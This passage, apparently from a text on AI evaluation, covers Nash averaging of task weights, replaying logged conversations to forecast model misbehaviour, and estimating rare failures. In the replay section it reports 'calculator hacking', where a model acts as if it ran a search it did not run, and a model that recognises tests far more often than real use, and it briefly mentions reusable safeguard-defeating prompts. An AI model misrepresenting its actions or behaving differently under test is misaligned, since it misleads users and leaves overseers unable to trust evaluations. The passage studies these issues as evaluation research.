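*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes calculating the task weights from the agents' scores. The method, Nash averaging, uses the same game against Nature as maximin, with agents as the policies and tasks as the scenarios. An agent's final score is its average score under the task weights that Nature, the adversary, chooses at an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread weights, as measured by entropy.

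These task weights are a least favourable prior for maximin. In the table of five policies, the most even such prior has about 11.5 per cent routine, 18 per cent unusual and 70.5 per cent hostile requests, and the Generalist and the Cautious policy tie for first place under it.

The weights depend on which agents take part, as the addition of the Guard shows.

| Policy | Nash average | With the Guard |
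|---|---:|---:|
| Specialist | 1.87 | 2.15 |
| Generalist | 4 | 4.62 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 |
| Compromise | 2.08 | 2.65 |
| Laggard | 3.70 | 4.08 |
| Guard | – | 4.62 |

Once the Guard can score 10 on hostile requests, the adversary gives those requests only 46 per cent of the weight. Unusual requests get the other 54 per cent and routine requests get none. The Guard, which nobody would deploy, therefore moves the Cautious policy from joint first to fourth, behind the Laggard.

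Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a method that could include every available task without giving repeated tasks extra influence. In their example, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task changes the averages to about 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order. Their method, Nash averaging, divides a task's weight between the original and its copies.

Their theorem that exact copies of a task make no difference is slightly too strong when there are several equilibria. The proof shows that copying a task doesn't change the possible total weights, but copying can change which of them are most even. If the five-policy table lists hostile requests twice, the weights move from 11.5/18/70.5 to about 12.7/16.4/70.9. The two leading policies still tie, and the others' scores change only a little.

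Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to published results for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. Under Nash averaging, the human tied with the best agents. The researchers suggest that the usual average made agents look better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited the agents. The tie shows that the human did well on the games the adversary chose, but it is weak evidence of equal ability, because all agents with positive weight at an equilibrium must have the same score.

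According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks even when there is data on many. Evaluators also cannot give important tasks more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator may have good reason to disagree with the method's weights. For example, a developer whose logs are 80 per cent routine requests would have good reason to disagree if the method gave those requests no weight.

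### Tests drawn from real use

A developer with logs can weight tasks according to past use. OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in experiments that replayed old conversations with a new model, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages uniformly, so someone who sent 100 messages counted 100 times as much as someone who sent one. Sampling users instead would have produced different weights from the same logs.

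For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the replays with a very simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but had no significant advantage on the overall score chosen in advance. They were more useful when behaviour changed, and were more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

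The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. As with most of the largest errors, the main cause was the replay environment, which made the measured payoffs wrong.

Payoffs may also be wrong if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Using replayed conversations therefore reduces one possible source of error, although recognising a test doesn't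 prove that the model acted differently in it.

Replaying the work of agents is harder because their actions can alter files or send messages. If an unreleased model repeated those actions on live systems, it could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tested this on records from OpenAI's own programmers by giving a judge model one real and one simulated record and asking which was real. The judge chose a basic simulation 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

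### Failures too rare to see in a sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a test of 1 million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion.

Developers can test risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct for this, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain attack, and the attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A random sample of 1 million conversations contains about 100 attacks and probably no successes. If the developer tests 100,000 attacks instead, she should see about 100 successes. She can then multiply the success rate by the share of attacks in real use:

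$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

This gives her a much more precise success rate, but she still has to know how common the attack is. If attackers triple their share of traffic, the overall failure rate triples too.

Scoring a single answer to each test question can also miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. A benchmark with one attempt per request will almost certainly count such requests as safe. The paper proposes estimating these small probabilities with fewer samples, then using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to predict average and worst-case harm on requests outside the test set.

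In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request in a test produces a given behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry. They found that the largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of requests, so they extrapolated from the riskiest requests to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests. Developers can use such a forecast to learn that a failure is likely after release, even if it never occurred in testing.

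Estimates of very small probabilities are hard to evaluate. If the true probability is 1 in 10 million, estimates of zero and 1 in 100,000 both have tiny squared errors, although the first misses the risk entirely and the second overstates it by a factor of 100. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules designed for small probabilities, under which a forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It also estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing the event into more common steps. If each of four steps has a probability of 1/100 given the steps before it, the event has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

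These experiments estimate how often a model would produce one particular word or word fragment next, which is a much narrower problem than predicting harm in a conversation. Any such estimate also depends on the inputs tested. Someone who finds a prompt that reliably defeats an assistant's safeguards can use it thousands of times, so a failure that occurred once in 10 million ordinary conversations becomes common.
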